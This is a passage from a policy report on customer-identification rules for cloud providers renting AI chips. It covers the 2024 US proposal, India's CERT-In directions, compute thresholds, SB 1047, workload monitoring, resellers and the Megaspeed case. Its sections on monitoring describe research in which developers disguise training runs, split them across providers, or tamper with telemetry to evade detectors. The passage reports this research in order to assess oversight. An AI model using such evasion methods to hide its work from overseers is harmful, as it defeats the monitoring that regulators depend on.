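The 2024 version covers a broad range of services, including content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites near their readers, and services that translate web addresses into numerical ones. It excludes companies that register web addresses. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the definition had no "coherent and rational scope" and wanted Commerce to gather more evidence before adopting any requirements. BSA, a software industry group, also asked for changes to the identification program, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

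The US proposal covers so many services because the 2021 order was about hackers, who don't need AI chips. Commerce refused to exempt small providers for a similar reason, since attackers could use those instead. The breadth looks excessive for AI alone, because few of the covered services could train or run a large model, and a rule limited to AI chips would leave most of them out.

Commerce estimated the total cost of compliance at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. For the low estimate, it assumed about 25 providers. For the high one, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. Running the checks and updating each company's program three times a year account for about $144 million of the high estimate.

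The cost of each check is more informative. Commerce assumed that an employee would need about 20 minutes per new account, at $118 an hour including overheads, or roughly $39. It also assumed that each provider would open only 100 to 1,000 such accounts a year, which is hard to believe of the four large companies that Commerce says dominate the market. A provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million at that rate, so it would surely automate the work. Commerce didn't estimate what the software would cost, and it didn't count customers who give up halfway through or choose a foreign provider.

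The estimate of the government's own costs also contains a mistake. Commerce gives $409,200 for two officials spending ten hours each on 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, but those numbers multiply to just over $1 million. Commerce had no figure for the benefits, because it lacked data on how many attacks used American cloud services and how many of those the rule would prevent.

So the estimate can't show whether the scheme is worth having, but it suggests that cost is a weak objection to checking large AI customers. Even at a hundred times Commerce's figure, a check would cost $3,900, which is trivial beside the price of renting 500 chips for three months. The burden falls on providers with very large numbers of small accounts.

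### What became of the proposal

Comments closed on 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. As of December 2026 the proposal appears dormant, neither final nor formally withdrawn. This is an inference from the lack of any later notice, since Commerce has not publicly stated its plans.

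Commerce could probably still finalize part of the proposal. In March 2026 the president extended the emergency behind the 2021 order until April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The identification program and the special measures come from that order. The training reports and the specific duties for foreign resellers came from Biden's revoked order, so Commerce would need another legal basis for them.

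Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that a wave of rules from the Federal Communications Commission raises serious questions about the purpose and future of the office that would run the scheme. Commerce has meanwhile turned to export controls to deal with Chinese companies renting American chips, most recently in the remote-access rule of November 2026. Morrison Foerster advises cloud and data center operators to assess promptly how that rule affects their customer checks. A provider therefore has a stronger legal reason to look for Tessaly's parent than the 2024 proposal would have given it.

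### India's rule

India's rule goes further than the US proposal and involves less paperwork. On 28 April 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions to data centers, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location by routing traffic through the provider's servers. These companies must register accurate details of their customers, whether Indian or foreign.

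Providers must record the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of the rental, the IP addresses assigned to the customer, and the email address, IP address and time logged at sign-up. They must also record why the customer is hiring the service and the customer's "ownership pattern".

| | US proposal | India's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed in January 2024, not in force | In force since 2022 |
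| Whose identity the provider verifies | Foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners | All customers |
| Ownership | Individuals with 25 percent or substantial control | "Ownership pattern", with no threshold |
| Purpose of the rental | No general duty to ask | Required |
| How long records last | Two years after closure or last use | Five years after the customer leaves, or longer if another law requires it |
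| What the government receives | Annual certification of the program | Information on demand when CERT-In responds to or tries to prevent an incident |

Under India's rule, a provider would have to record who owns Tessaly and what it wants the chips for, neither of which the American identification program would require. The ownership requirement could cover a corporate parent, and an honest answer would disclose an owner in Shenzhen. But the directions don't say how far up the ownership chain a provider must look, and only the name, address and contact numbers need validation. If Tessaly gave its purpose as medical imaging, the provider would only have to record that answer.

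Trade associations from India's main commercial partners asked CERT-In to reconsider the directions, and CERT-In postponed the validation requirement from June to September 2022. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India because they advertised that they kept no records of user activity. Some kept offering Indian IP addresses from servers in other countries, so their customers were largely unaffected. SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court.

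Large cloud providers had more reason to stay, since they had Indian data centers and many Indian business customers. Amazon's Indian cloud subsidiary added a verification step in which customers state the account's purpose and the type of owner, and supply an identity document. Companies also name a senior manager. A very large provider can therefore build such a check into its normal sign-up process, though the type of owner reveals much less than the customer's full ownership structure would.

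Breaking the directions can lead to a year in prison, a fine or both. Little public information exists on how often CERT-In inspects customer records or punishes cloud providers for bad ones. The best-known government action since the directions were issued concerned VPNs. In January 2025 TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores on government orders. Those removals are little evidence of whether Indian cloud providers have correct information about the companies renting their chips.

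## GPU clusters and large training runs: what triggers a check and what operators can see

India's rule requires providers to record who their customers are, even a student renting one small server. Schemes written for AI usually set a minimum size instead. Customers above it must go beyond ordinary account sign-up and explain who they are and sometimes what they intend to train.

### Why the checks start with large users

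Heim and Egan (2023) argued for a minimum size in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment they sent to BIS. They said that a Chinese company renting a small number of advanced chips gains little that it couldn't already get at home, but that very heavy use suggests work on a frontier model.

Few customers rent on that scale, so a provider can look at each one closely. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. No provider could do that for a million small accounts. A high minimum also reduces the privacy problem, because customers who spend tens of millions of dollars on chips are companies, and data protection laws such as the EU's mostly protect individuals.

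To keep some watch on smaller users, Heim and Egan proposed that providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much AI computing power they had contracted to each region of the world. A jump in small orders from China might mean that developers there were splitting up a large project, or sending routine work abroad to free their own chips for training. The regional totals wouldn't identify anyone, but officials could use them to decide when to start asking for customers' names.

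### Three thresholds, converted into chips

US rules have measured size in three different units. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for a training run. For a cluster, it set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second of rated speed, provided that a network faster than 100 gigabits per second connected the machines. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

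The three are easier to compare in terms of one chip, Nvidia's H100:

| Threshold | What it measures | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | All the arithmetic in one training run | 32,500, working for 90 days |
| 10^20 operations per second | The rated speed of one cluster | 101,000, counting 16-bit operations |
| 12,000,000 TPP | Computing power that data centers supply to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | 758 |

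The last row works out as follows.

1. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832 TPP.
2. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so the 758th chip takes the total over the line.
3. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at 989 trillion operations per second. A real training run reaches perhaps 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Together, 758 chips would perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second.
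4. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in that time.

That is roughly one forty-third of 10^26. The same 758 chips would need more than ten years to reach the executive order's line.

The remote-access rule therefore applies to customers far below the frontier, but they would still have enough computing power to train or run large models. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that surprised American developers at the end of 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train by the usual estimate. At the speed above, 758 H100s could do that in a little over four months. They could also run perhaps twenty copies of a large finished model, if each copy takes a few dozen chips. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS refers to computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models.

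With newer hardware, a customer reaches the threshold with fewer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, each capable of about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 40,000 TPP. One rack totals 2,880,000 TPP, so a customer crosses the threshold with its fifth rack. Five racks training at 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation would perform about 2.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

The rule is a little awkward for the later GB300 version, which is about 50% faster than the earlier one at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 16 bits. The extra 4-bit speed mostly helps with running models, but TPP counts whichever bit length gives the highest result. Each GB300 rack therefore scores 4,320,000, and the third crosses the threshold, even though three racks could do only about 1.7 × 10^24 operations of 16-bit training in 90 days.

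Tessaly Imaging, whose parent is in Shenzhen, wants 500 chips. That many H100s would total 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but 500 GB200 chips would total 20 million, which is over it. A provider that asked only how many chips Tessaly wanted couldn't tell whether the order exceeded the threshold.

The provider also has to know which computing power to add together. Morrison Foerster says the rule counts computing power at one data center or across "linked data centers", and describes the total as power supplied to "companies" based in the listed places. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes it as power supplied to "an entity". The difference matters because, if BIS adds up all such customers, Tessaly's 500 H100s and another Chinese-owned company's 300 would together cross the threshold, though neither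 would alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the counting method in their comments to BIS.

The executive order's two thresholds also allowed a reportable training run to take place on a cluster too small to be reported. Running at 40 percent of its rated speed, a cluster just large enough to report would finish a 10^26-operation run in 29 days, and one a third of that size could finish it in 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimated that the 90-day run would take about 60,000 H100s at 34 percent utilisation, but the correct figure at the chip's 16-bit speed is about 38,000. They accepted that the cluster threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

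### Reporting a training run

The 2024 US proposal would require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and to tell the Commerce Department when they know that a deal with a foreign person would or could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The full text in AGORA gives providers 15 days to report this, counted from the deal or from when they learn about it.

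The report would cover the customer and the run. The customer's part repeats most of what the provider collected at sign-up and adds the "ultimate beneficial owner", a term that the proposal doesn't define. The part about the run would include:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and end dates;
- the type of AI chip;
- how the customer stores the trained model and controls access to it;
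- any security incident in the previous four years in which someone got unauthorised access to a model's weights or source code.

A provider could estimate the first three from its own records and the customer's order. It would have to ask the customer about the rest and might have no way to check the answers. Commerce could ask further questions, and the provider would have another 15 days to reply. If the customer bought through a foreign reseller, the reseller would report to the provider, which would pass the report on to Commerce within 30 days of the deal.

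Worked examples illustrate the reporting duty. An American company that invests in a foreign startup partly by giving it cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the startup would use them to train such a model. A company that agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer would have to report later if changes during training made the model more capable than planned. A company that trains a model on its own machines in someone else's building would file the report itself, rather than leaving it to the landlord.

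The proposal doesn't specify how many operations would trigger a report. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately so that it could update them without rewriting the rule. Heim and Egan supported 10^26 operations as the initial threshold because it excluded existing models and would cover the next generation. At that threshold, nobody would have filed a report on Tessaly. Even if it secretly used all 500 of its H100s for its parent's language model, they would perform only about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in three months.

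A report also wouldn't stop a training run. Heim and colleagues noted that the government had no explicit authority to make a provider halt a foreign customer's run because someone might misuse the model later. The "special measures" in the same proposal required a record of hacking. Officials alarmed by a report could ask more questions or look for another law to use.

### California's SB 1047

One section of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have put similar duties on cluster operators, for American customers as well as foreign ones. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the public debate was about the bill's duties for AI developers.

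The bill borrowed the executive order's definition of a cluster. The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
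- repeat these checks each time a customer came back for that much computing power;
- keep the IP addresses from which people managed the account, with dates and times;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything that the customer was using to train or run its models.

SB 1047 would have required operators to ask for a customer's purpose, which the US identification program does not, but it had no rule about who owned the customer. A Delaware subsidiary with an honest business plan could have passed the check, whoever owned it. Operators would also have needed the ability to carry out a shutdown, but the section didn't specify when they had to use it.

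Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of any size threshold, but a less convincing reason to drop the cluster duties, which would have placed only a small burden on a handful of operators and would not have stopped anyone from regulating small models separately. California's next law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, put duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

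### What an operator can see without reading the data

An operator that asks for a customer's purpose must then decide whether to believe the answer. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, is largely about this problem and describes four jobs a provider could do for a regulator.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the customer's model from theft. Locks, guards and firewalls work well enough against opportunists, but almost certainly not against government-backed hackers. As a *record keeper*, it stores information about who used what, which the government can obtain through the usual legal channels. As a *verifier*, it compares what customers declare with what they do. As an *enforcer*, it withholds, slows or cuts off computing power. For instance, it might refuse to start a very large training job until the developer proves it has notified the government.

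Record keeping and cutting off accounts are routine already. The uncertain part is verification, which depends on what the provider's data can reveal:

| Data | What the provider can learn | Whether the customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all, since the provider does the measuring |
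| Readings from the cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job, and roughly how hard | To some extent, probably by making the work slower |
| Readings from each chip: activity, memory traffic | A closer estimate of the arithmetic and the kind of work | To some extent, probably by making the work slower |
| The customer's code, data and settings | What the model is and what it learned from | The provider normally can't look |

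An operator can use the bill alone to estimate the most computation a customer could have done. If Tessaly rents 500 H100s for three months, it can perform at most about 3.8 × 10^24 16-bit operations with them, and 1.5 × 10^24 is more realistic. The bill doesn't show whether Tessaly trained one model or twenty, or left the chips idle. Traffic between the machines narrows this down, because chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly. Two groups of machines that never communicate are probably doing separate jobs.

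Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as the total amount of computing. A developer might do part of a run with one provider and the rest with another to keep each total below the threshold, but each provider would still see computing at the speed of a very large run.

In 2024 a frontier training run was fairly distinctive. It used tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, and the chips exchanged data with each other in regular patterns but sent little to the internet, whereas a chatbot service has to exchange data with its users all day. Six cloud providers, large and small, told Heim and colleagues that providers often already collect data on chip use and network traffic to improve their service.

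The paper suggests that providers list which of the chip configurations they sell could train a frontier model efficiently, verify the identity of anyone who wants one, and ask what the customer intends to do with it. Software would then compare the readings with the stated use, and staff would follow up when the two don't match or the result is unclear.

This would catch a customer who says it is running a chatbot but is training a model. It wouldn't help much with Tessaly, which said from the start that it wanted to train and might have lied only about the kind of model. "Confidential computing" hardware might eventually let a customer prove one fact, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

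### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues cited researchers whose software had sorted AI jobs among ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted that a cloud provider would do as well, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliably distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work as unsolved.

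*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to any code or data. The software used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's to Nvidia's B200. Some runs trained models, some ran finished models, and others did unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

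In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and measured the current millions of times a second. Their software could use five seconds of recording to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for AI models it hadn't seen before. Training stood out mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters, which it doesn't do when a finished model answers questions.

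Both teams then disguised training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise and tested each on software that had learned only from the other 19. Accuracy averaged 92.2 percent, but it fell below 90 percent for five families and to about 43 percent for the hardest. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. Their software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time. An extra rule raised that to 98 percent or more, but they wrote the rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so it may help less against new ones.

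Gargiulo and Kulp's methods for disguising training cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent, which would stretch a 90-day run to between four and ten months. That delay would be a serious setback for a developer racing to the frontier, though one with money and time might accept it.

False alarms may be the bigger problem for an ordinary cloud provider. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that wasn't training. Suppose 1,000 customers say they only run finished models, and 20 of them are lying. The software would catch nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 30 honest customers. Since most flagged customers would be honest, a flag is a poor reason to close an account, though it is a reason to ask the customer a question. The provider could make flags more reliable by measuring for longer, or by using the software only on very large customers.

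*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests software taught to recognise training. It also tests a detector that is given no examples of training and looks for departures from the work the customer declared. The second approach might suit providers better, because a provider that already collects declarations would have something to compare against and wouldn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training.

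These experiments were all far smaller than a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari's largest used eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single chip. Larger runs might well be easier to spot because they produce so much traffic between machines, but that still needs to be tested on a real cluster.

The distinction may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that developers increasingly improve a model after its main training run, or get better answers by letting it compute longer on each question. A government that watches only for training could miss much of what makes a model capable, and the paper finds no comprehensive scheme for governing the rest.

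### Work split among providers or sites

A developer could try to avoid a check by splitting a large training run into smaller ones, as some bank customers split a large payment to avoid a report. Banks call this structuring.

A frontier run is hard to hide by splitting it across providers. If ten providers shared a run of 10^26 operations equally, each would still see a customer using about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, several times the remote-access rule's threshold. To bring each share down to 100 chips, the developer would need 325 accounts, each passing whatever checks applied, and would have to coordinate the work over slow connections. Smaller projects are easier to split. Tessaly could divide its 500 chips into five orders of 100, none of which would attract attention.

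To help providers share information about such customers, Heim and Egan suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. It would reveal that Tessaly was renting from both providers, but wouldn't connect Tessaly with a second company that its owners had set up under another name. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well providers check who owns their customers.

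Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that providers and regulators could detect training runs split across providers. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. If a customer can disguise each provider's part of the run as another kind of work, providers and regulators will have no suspicious activity to add up.

Slow network links have been the technical obstacle to splitting a training run across sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so a slow link makes all of them wait. A large company can avoid this with its own fast connections, and Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its data centers in 2023. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before sharing results. In January 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that one of these, Streaming DiLoCo, gave similar results for models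 with billions of parameters while needing about one-hundredth of the network capacity.

By 2026 a group had used methods of this kind to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on computers that participants connected over the ordinary internet. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the run took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about a fifth of what 758 H100s could do in 90 days, and less than 0.5% of 10^26.

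Training over the internet works, but the known examples are still far from the frontier. The rules may need to change before that gap closes. The executive order and SB 1047 both defined a cluster partly by its fast network, so machines that rarely need to communicate wouldn't fit the definition. The remote-access rule handles this better because it counts data centers together if a network joins them into a unified whole, though it is less clear that two unrelated providers serving the same customer would count as linked.

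### Developers that own their clusters

Executive Order 14110 made developers that trained on their own chips responsible for reporting. Companies that owned or were building a cluster above the order's threshold had to report its existence and location, and American developers had to report their very large training runs. President Trump ended both requirements when he revoked the order.

The chip seller and any landlord can identify a cluster's owner but can't tell what the owner is training. If the owner rents out spare chips, it becomes a provider for those customers, and a provider's usual duties could apply to it.

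Heim and colleagues propose extending a provider's duties to internal computing, which would at least create records in a standard form. But the people keeping those records would answer to the same chief executive as the people building the models, and that executive might be under pressure to finish a model first. A regulator would therefore want evidence that didn't come from the company.

Collecting that evidence is harder than monitoring a cloud customer. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a tenant, which controls only the programs it runs, and an operator, which controls the whole machine. A tenant can't change the provider's readings, but an operator could switch them off, invent them or replay old ones. Software that is 98 percent accurate on genuine readings would then be worthless. Their method would work on operators only if the chips protected the readings from tampering.

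A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's avoids this, because the inspector owns it and the current in a cable is hard to fake. But the inspector has to get into the building and probably stay there. That might be acceptable under a treaty between governments that distrust each other, but it is difficult to imagine for every company with a few thousand chips.

### Checking where the chips are

Chip location verification would check whether a chip is still in the country where the buyer said it would be. In the most common design, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. The server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, which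 is about 2,600 kilometres away. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips.

This would mainly help against smuggling, which customer checks at a cloud provider don't address. It could also help with owned clusters. If a government knew where every advanced chip was, it could see that 40,000 of them were in one place, even if the owner hadn't reported a cluster.

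Location reporting would not reveal who was using the chips. Tessaly's rented chips would accurately report that they were in Singapore while engineers in Shenzhen trained a model on them. Rahman and Tajdari make the same point about chip registers: knowing where the hardware is isn't enough unless the regulator also knows what the hardware is doing.

A chip that stops responding might have been moved to Shenzhen, or it might be in a storeroom waiting for repair, so someone would have to check in person.

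## Resellers and other intermediaries

Even a chip's owner may not know who is using it, because computing power and model access often reach users through an intermediary. The original supplier checks the intermediary but sees all of the intermediary's customers as one account.

Suppose Tessaly Imaging, the X-ray company with a parent in Shenzhen, rents its 500 chips from a reseller in Jakarta. The reseller already rents 4,000 chips from an American cloud provider and has passed the provider's checks by supplying its certificate of incorporation, its owners' names and its bank details. When Tessaly's project starts, the provider sees only that 500 of the reseller's chips have become busier. It might work out from network traffic that those 500 are training a single model, but not whose model it is. The reseller has the names of Tessaly and its owners on file if it asked for them. If Tessaly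 then sublets half of its chips, even the reseller may not know who is using them.

### Five kinds of intermediary

| Intermediary | What it sells | What the original supplier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized cloud reseller | Capacity from a larger cloud, under a contract that allows resale | The reseller, and sometimes a separate account for each of its customers |
| GPU rental company, or "neocloud" | Time on chips that it owns or leases | A buyer of chips and a delivery address |
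| GPU marketplace | Time on other people's spare chips, for a commission | The chips' first buyer, who may never deal with the renter |
| API aggregator | Many companies' models through a single account | The aggregator's account and the text of the requests |
| Unauthorized account reseller | Access through accounts that the supplier does not allow it to resell | What look like ordinary customers |

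A supplier has more influence over authorized resellers than over other intermediaries, because it knows they are reselling and can cancel their contracts. It can also require them to open a separate account for each customer, which gives the supplier a name to screen.

A neocloud is itself a cloud provider, and its supplier sells chips or servers and has little control over them after delivery. On a marketplace, the chips may belong to a small firm with a few idle machines and no means of investigating a renter's owners, so only the marketplace is likely to investigate them.

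When people use a model through an aggregator, the API provider can still read each request, but unless the aggregator labels its users, the provider can't tell whether a hundred worrying requests came from one person or many. If the provider closes the aggregator's account, it cuts off all of the aggregator's users. With unauthorized resale, the supplier doesn't even know there is an intermediary.

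### Reseller duties in the 2024 US proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, which has not become law, treats American and foreign resellers differently. An American reseller would count as a cloud provider and have all of a provider's duties. It could adopt its supplier's customer identification program (CIP) by agreement instead of writing its own. This would matter to small firms, and Commerce's figures suggest there are many. Of the 1,812 American telecommunications resellers it counted, 1,791 had 500 employees or fewer.

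A foreign reseller is a foreign person that opens an account with an American provider in order to supply all or part of the service to someone else. Commerce would regulate these companies through their American suppliers, as follows:

1. The American provider may start or continue a relationship only with a foreign reseller that has a written CIP and applies it. The program must meet the same standard as the provider's own.
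2. The reseller collects the same details as an American provider would, from names and sources of payment to IP addresses. It verifies every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, and keeps the records for the same two years.
3. The provider gives Commerce information about its resellers' programs, reports any changes and certifies each year that the programs are up to date. If Commerce asks for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider has ten calendar days to supply it.
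4. If the provider receives evidence that a reseller has failed to maintain or apply its program, or evidence of hacking, it must report the hacking, close the accounts involved and end the reseller relationship within 30 calendar days.

The provider would therefore receive the reseller's procedures but usually not the names of the reseller's customers. Investigators who wanted to know about Tessaly would still need the file in Jakarta. The main exception is that the reseller would have to name the customer under the separate duty to report large training runs.

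The fourth step is severe, but it applies only once evidence reaches the provider, and Commerce's explanation sets no standard for how hard the provider must look for it. Providers may have a reason not to look, because ending the relationship could cut off 2,000 honest customers over a reseller's failure to check a few others, and the provider would lose the income from all of them. Commerce recognised that termination might cause contractual difficulties and asked for comments on them. It would also let providers apply for an exemption for a particular reseller.

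A longer chain of resellers could weaken the scheme further. If the Jakarta reseller sold capacity to a smaller one in Bangkok, which sold it to Tessaly, the Bangkok firm would have no account with an American provider and so might count only as a customer. The Jakarta firm would have to identify the Bangkok firm and its owners, but perhaps not Tessaly. Commerce could have closed this gap explicitly, because President Trump's 2021 order had asked for rules on verifying foreign "sub-lessees" as well as direct customers.

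The definition also leaves out foreign neoclouds that own their chips and run them abroad, because they don't need an account with an American cloud provider. Megaspeed, the best-known intermediary under US investigation, appears to be one of these.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, with its main data centers in Malaysia. US officials suspect that it helped Chinese companies get around export controls. It denies wrongdoing.

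A supplier that checked only identity would have found nothing alarming in Megaspeed's public records. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed, and the only officers listed for either company are two Singapore citizens. Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an outline of a New York Times investigation, describes Megaspeed as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors.

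The records may also have omitted the person in charge. AsiaOne cites media reports that Alice Huang stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in late 2023. But the Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, calls her the chief executive whom American agents interviewed in June 2025. If both accounts are right, a supplier that relied on the company register in 2024 would have recorded the wrong person as in control.

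Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023, but its assets grew from $33 million that year to $3 billion in 2024. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Thairath Online cites, the company's own cash would have paid for less than a thousandth of the Nvidia equipment it brought in, and it gave no account of who funded the rest.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, describes a customer's advance payment to Megaspeed, based on corporate and customs records that Bloomberg obtained. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, set up a Singapore subsidiary called Apex in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million that June. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was to rent computing power to Alibaba and that the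 payment served as a deposit.

Because of the deposit, the main user was probably identifiable before the chips arrived. A seller that asked how a company with no revenue could afford the chips might have learned about Apex, and looking into Apex's owner would have led to Alibaba. The deposit isn't suspicious in itself, since neoclouds commonly wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

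#### What the suppliers knew

According to World Trade Scanner, Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through another intermediary, the American subsidiary of Inspur. Inspur is a Chinese server maker that the US had already sanctioned for aiding China's military.

Nvidia had some ties to its customer Megaspeed, however. Megaspeed describes itself on its website as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and World Trade Scanner reports that one of its executives socialised with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Little is public about what either Nvidia or Inspur's subsidiary checked before the sales.

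The Department of Justice's timeline suggests that the government acted before Nvidia did. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person.

Yet Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had ties to China when the New York Times published its investigation that October. The denial is compatible with the "no sell" listing, because a seller may drop a customer as a precaution during an investigation. But it is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's origins in 7Road and its deal with Alibaba, unless Nvidia meant something narrow by "ties".

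#### What would have been illegal

The suspicions about Megaspeed are really about three different things, and a different check would be needed for each.

| Suspicion | Legal position when the chips arrived in 2024 | What a supplier would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed sent chips on to China | Illegal without a license | Where the chips are |
| Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese | The sale itself needed a license, even for delivery to Malaysia | Who owns Megaspeed |
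| Chinese companies used the chips remotely | Generally allowed | Who Megaspeed's customers are |

Thairath Online reports that American investigators are looking at the first two. The third has the most public evidence and is the one that was generally legal. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now covers large rentals of this kind, including those that give Chinese companies only what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "indirect" access.

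The replies from Megaspeed and Alibaba mostly concern whether chips were diverted. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and review its export compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could show that no chips are missing, but not who has been using them. Alibaba said that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, which could be true even if Alibaba rented thousands of them.

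#### Where the investigation stands

Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Eight days later, the Commerce and Justice Departments published a joint statement, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. They said the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection, but did not address the lawyer's role.

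On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List. American suppliers now need a license to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and Commerce will normally refuse it. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that Commerce based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim to have proved any. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and plans to challenge it. As of late November, no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported, and *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) describes the American and Singaporean investigations as ongoing.

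### Anthropic and the proxy services

Megaspeed was a registered company with a website. The resellers that Anthropic described in February 2026 looked like thousands of separate customers.

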